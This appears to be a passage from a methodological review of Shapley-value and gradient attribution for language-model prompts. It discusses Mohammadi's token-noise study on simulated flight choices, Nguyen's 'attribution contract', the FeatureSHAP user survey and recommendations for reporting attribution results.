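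Mohammadi (2024) used Shapley values to study which parts of a prompt determined the choices of language models acting as simulated consumers. The paper, *Wait, It's All Token Noise?*, also circulated as *Explaining Large Language Models Decisions Using Shapley Values*. It covered a choice experiment and a test of cognitive biases. Mohammadi reported that words carrying little information had a disproportionate influence on the model's decisions, an effect he called token noise. Carnegie Mellon University's account gives articles and prepositions as examples of such words.

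In 2026 Mohammadi rewrote the study as *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, using four models with public weights: Qwen 3.8 27B, Meta's Muse Glimmer and two sizes of Google's Gemma 4. In the main example, a model chooses between flight A, which costs $200 and takes five hours, and flight B, which costs $350 and takes two. It must answer with a single letter. Sixteen versions of the question cover every combination of the prices and times, and there are similar sets for hotels and smartphones.

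The value of each perturbed prompt is the log-odds of answering A rather than B. Mohammadi read the probabilities directly from the model, so the values contain no decoding noise. He split the flight prompt into 49 features, mostly single words, replaced absent words with underscores, and estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. He then calculated the attribute share, which is the part of the total credit that goes to the prices and travel times:

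$$q=\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal A}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i}|\phi_i|}$$

Here 𝒜 contains the two prices and two travel times. Their share on the main example was 11.2% for Muse Glimmer. If all 49 features received equal credit, these four would hold 8.2%, so the low figure partly reflects how few they are. Across the sixteen flight questions, the median share ranged from 8.6% for Muse Glimmer to 37.7% for the larger Gemma model.

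These results differ from the 2024 claim about articles and prepositions. Muse Glimmer's highest-scoring feature was the letter B in "Answer with a single letter, A or B", an instruction the model needs. With Qwen, the median share rose from 19.1% to a majority when Mohammadi also counted shared content words, such as "flights", the option labels and the two letters in the instruction. Function words, punctuation and line breaks therefore received less than half the credit.

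Irrelevant details do have some real influence on the models' answers. Four invisible characters after the question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, and five blank lines lowered the smaller Gemma model's from 0.915 to 0.593. Mohammadi chose these two cases because of their effect, but adding line breaks changed the log-odds on all sixteen flight questions for three of the four models.

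He also tested every combination of a $150 price change and ten harmless edits, such as replacing "costs" with "is priced at". For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the flight questions. For both Gemma models, the price change received more on three quarters of them. All these prompts were complete questions, so damage from deletion can't explain the results.

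The word-level scores are less reliable because they depend on prompts full of underscores. The table compares three measures for Muse Glimmer on the main example, covering the four attribute values and the four other words with the largest Shapley values. Positive numbers favour flight A.

| Word | Shapley value | Effect when added alone | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
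| "5 hours" | −0.20 | 0.25 | −1.94 |
| "$350" | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" | −0.37 | 0.06 | −2.31 |
| "B." in the instruction | −1.30 | −4.94 | −2.00 |
| "B:" as option label | −0.95 | −3.88 | −1.75 |
| "or" in the instruction | −0.72 | −0.12 | −3.06 |
| "A" in the instruction | 0.44 | 0.69 | −1.13 |

Among these eight words, the prices and times account for 19% of the Shapley credit, ignoring signs, but 49% of the leave-one-out effects. The Shapley values give "B." more credit than leave-one-out does, partly because they include its effect in nearly empty prompts. Adding "B." to a prompt of underscores multiplies the odds of answering B by about 140, perhaps because the model repeats the only letter in the prompt. This effect is part of the model's behavior, but it reveals little about how the model compares flights.

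The analyst also cannot spot a degraded reply here, because the calculation considers only the probabilities of A and B. If the instruction is missing, the model may be about to write something other than A or B.

Mohammadi tested whether the underscores were responsible by replacing absent words with nothing or with random tokens. Across these tests and others that changed the scale for the value, Qwen's median attribute share was between 16.4% and 24.6%. But these replacements all leave an unnatural prompt, so their agreement can't rule out a shared distortion. The choice of features had a larger effect. The share was 40.8% when he divided the prompt into ten phrases, and 64.7% when he kept the four attribute values separate and merged everything else.

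The evidence supports the claim that irrelevant details can change a simulated choice, but not a fixed estimate of how much of the choice they determine. On ten flight questions where one flight was clearly better, every model chose it with a probability above 0.9. There appears to be no independent replication of the word-level result. Shimgekar and colleagues found that a single random word can lower accuracy, but this supports only the claim that irrelevant details can change a choice.

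### The Attribution Contract

The Shapley and leave-one-out columns disagree because they measure different things. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that an attribution score has no fixed meaning until the analyst states what it measures. In this statement, called the contract, the analyst specifies the quantity that the scores divide (such as a log probability), what is held fixed, the output to explain, the process that generates it, and the features that can receive scores.

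Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words already written help the model predict "noir", so they may deserve high scores in an explanation of how it chose that word. To find which part of the prompt accounts for "noir", in this case "black", the analyst holds the earlier French words fixed and scores only the English prompt.

Nguyen measured the difference on 120 factual questions with OLMoE-1B-7B, a small language model. He used Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each token along a path from a blank input to the real one. When every token could receive a score, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total, the user's question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and the tokens that format the chat 36%. A user who read these scores as an explanation of the prompt's influence would underestimate the question's importance,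 a mistake that Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

Restricting the scores to the prompt also changed the ranking of its tokens. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.63, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed in the top five. Just switching from the next token's probability to its log probability gave a rank correlation of 0.47.

These figures come from a gradient method and answers of at most 16 tokens, so they may not apply to attribution by sampling. But the choice of scale can reverse a ranking there too. Suppose three passages a, b and c give the base answer these probabilities: 0.01 with a alone, 0.001 with b alone, 0.4 with a and c, and 0.6 with b and c. The difference between the Shapley values of a and b is

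$$\phi_a-\phi_b=\tfrac12\bigl[v(a)-v(b)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(ac)-v(bc)\bigr]$$

Passage b scores 0.096 higher than passage a on the probability scale, but a scores 0.95 higher than b on the log scale, because the logarithm magnifies the difference between two prompts that both make the answer very unlikely. If those prompts are damaged, the damage may determine which passage ranks first.

Nguyen also examined completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to the change in output, which corresponds to efficiency for Shapley values. OLMoE often violated it by a wide margin, mainly because the model switches between internal sub-networks along the path. The scores were still useful. When he removed the highest-scoring tokens first, the score-based rankings did better than random ones for 91% of the explained tokens. Scores can also satisfy completeness without being useful, since the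 planet scores add up to 1 whether or not they include the effect of invented arrays.

### One answer or general behaviour

To test an explanation of a fixed text, Nguyen recommends altering the prompt and scoring the original text again. Letting the model write a new reply tests something different, so ContextCite and TokenSHAP estimate different quantities. ContextCite measures how strongly each passage supports one particular answer, while TokenSHAP measures how closely new replies resemble that answer. When the planet prompt contains only the format instruction, the invented list gets a value of 0.4 because it resembles the base answer, even though the probability of that exact base answer might be close to zero.

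Neither method describes how a model behaves in general. Mohammadi inserted "only" before the $200 price, a cue meant to make the cheaper flight look more attractive. In the original wording, this raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing that flight from 0.438 to 0.531. He then tried the cue in all 1,024 combinations of the ten harmless edits. It raised the probability in 347 of them, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248.

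The word "only" therefore made the cheaper flight more likely in the original prompt, but it does not generally have this effect on Muse Glimmer. To make a general claim, an analyst must test a sample of prompts as well as a sample of coalitions, and include the variation between prompts in the reported uncertainty.

### FeatureSHAP's survey of 37 practitioners

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* reports what 37 participants thought of FeatureSHAP's explanations. The researchers recruited them from their own academic network and described them as practitioners, although 18 were doctoral students, eight were master's students and only seven worked in industry.

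Each participant judged explanations of three programs and three code summaries generated by GPT-4.1-nano. Participants saw the input, the output, and highlights that showed each feature's percentage. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the most strongly highlighted parts were the most important to the output. This rating was the measure of faithfulness. To measure usefulness, the researchers asked whether the highlights helped participants understand the output, check it against the input, and decide whether to accept, modify or reject it.

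In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, participants gave median ratings of 4 for both faithfulness and usefulness, with most of the middle half of ratings between 3 and 5. The second programming example had a median faithfulness rating of 3. One participant commented that they planned to improve the prompt after seeing the highlights. Another feared accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well while overlooking the rest.

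Nobody rated random highlights or highlights from another method, so the survey can't show how much of the approval was due to FeatureSHAP's calculations. The researchers also collected opinions about decisions but didn't observe any decisions, so it is unknown whether the highlights helped anyone catch an error.

A deeper problem with the faithfulness rating is that participants couldn't see how the model produced its output, so they could only compare the highlights with their own ideas about what should matter. Suppose a model summarises a function from its name and ignores the code inside. A faithful explanation would highlight the name, but a participant who expects the code to matter might rate it poorly. Plausible highlights could also get high ratings even if they came from a method that never ran the model, such as the GPT-5-mini baseline in the injection tests.

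Scores can also match expectations when degraded outputs have distorted them. If replies without the task should count as 0, the correct planet scores are 0.80, 0.20 and 0. If the model instead lists planets whenever the format instruction appears without the task, and each list gets a value of 0.4, the scores become 0.60, 0.40 and 0, which also look sensible. The researchers acknowledge that their ratings reflect participants' perceptions and that they can't claim the scores match the model's internal decision process.

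### Three uses and the errors they tolerate

Prompt debugging can tolerate the largest attribution errors, because the developer can test each suggestion. If a feature's score is too high, the developer may rewrite the feature, see no improvement and try something else. Deleting low-scoring text without testing the result is riskier. The FeatureSHAP paper suggests removing features with little impact to shorten prompts, but under leave-one-out, two copies of the same instruction may both score zero, and deleting both removes the instruction. Developers should test the shortened prompt on several inputs, because a requirement that makes no difference to one input may matter for another.

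Finding the passage behind an answer requires a reliable ranking but not exact scores. Methods such as TracLLM and ContextCite help by keeping the user's question in every prompt. The user can read the highest-scoring passage and check whether it supports the answer. Even if it does, the answer may have come from the model's training. To find out, the user can replace the passage with one that states a different fact and see whether the answer changes to match. An overlooked passage is harder to notice than a wrongly chosen one, so someone looking for malicious text should read beyond the top result.

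Explanations need to be most accurate when they are used to audit a model's reasons. Horovicz and Goldshmidt list bias mitigation and regulatory compliance among TokenSHAP's uses, but an auditor could mistake a low score for proof that a model ignored something. In one of Mohammadi's tests, adding "You are a consumer" lowered the smaller Gemma model's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562. The added sentence still received only about 1% of the credit, because Shapley values mostly reflect its effect in incomplete prompts. An auditor who suspects that a fact matters should change it in complete prompts and compare the effect with the effect of harmless paraphrases.

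Attribution can also test the reasons a model gives for its answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) presents CC-SHAP, which compares the tokens that influenced the answer with those that influenced the model's explanation. For a prompt of p tokens, the method samples only 2p + 1 coalitions (subsets of the tokens), so a 50-token prompt gets 101 out of about a quadrillion. If incomplete prompts disrupt the answer and the explanation in similar ways, their attribution scores may agree for that reason alone. Agreement therefore shows that the model is consistent by this measure, but not that it stated its real reasons.

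### What to report

Mohammadi recommends stating the features, the input that remains without them, the scale of the values and the uncertainty of the scores. He also reports the effect of adding each feature alone and of removing it from the full prompt, which reveals cases like "$350" where the Shapley value and the leave-one-out effect have opposite signs. Analysts using methods that collect free-text replies need to report more, since readers can't judge the values without seeing what the model wrote. The table shows what an analyst could report for the planet prompt, alongside the model's version and settings.

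| Item | Planet prompt |
|---|---|
| question | how each sentence affects the similarity of new replies to this base answer |
| features and removal | three sentences, deleted from the text |
| value function | similarity to the base answer, with the exact formula |
| number of draws | all eight coalitions, one stored reply each |
| sample outputs | invented array of planets, 0.4; array of bee facts, 0.1 |
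| share degraded | four of eight replies, with half of the weight in every score |
| scores for task, format and bees | 0.70, 0.35, −0.05 |
| scores with a floor of 0 for replies without the task | 0.80, 0.20, 0 |

The analyst should also give an interval for each score and state which source of error it covers. Mohammadi's 95% interval for Muse Glimmer's attribute share of 11.2% runs from 9.8% to 12.4%. It covers only the error from choosing orders at random, and even this limited interval required up to 50,000 evaluations for one question. The planet scores use every coalition, so an interval for them would cover only decoding noise.

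The sample outputs should include the replies with the most weight, which for Shapley values come from nearly empty and nearly full prompts. If the analyst publishes all the stored replies, readers can apply a different value function or floor without querying the model again.
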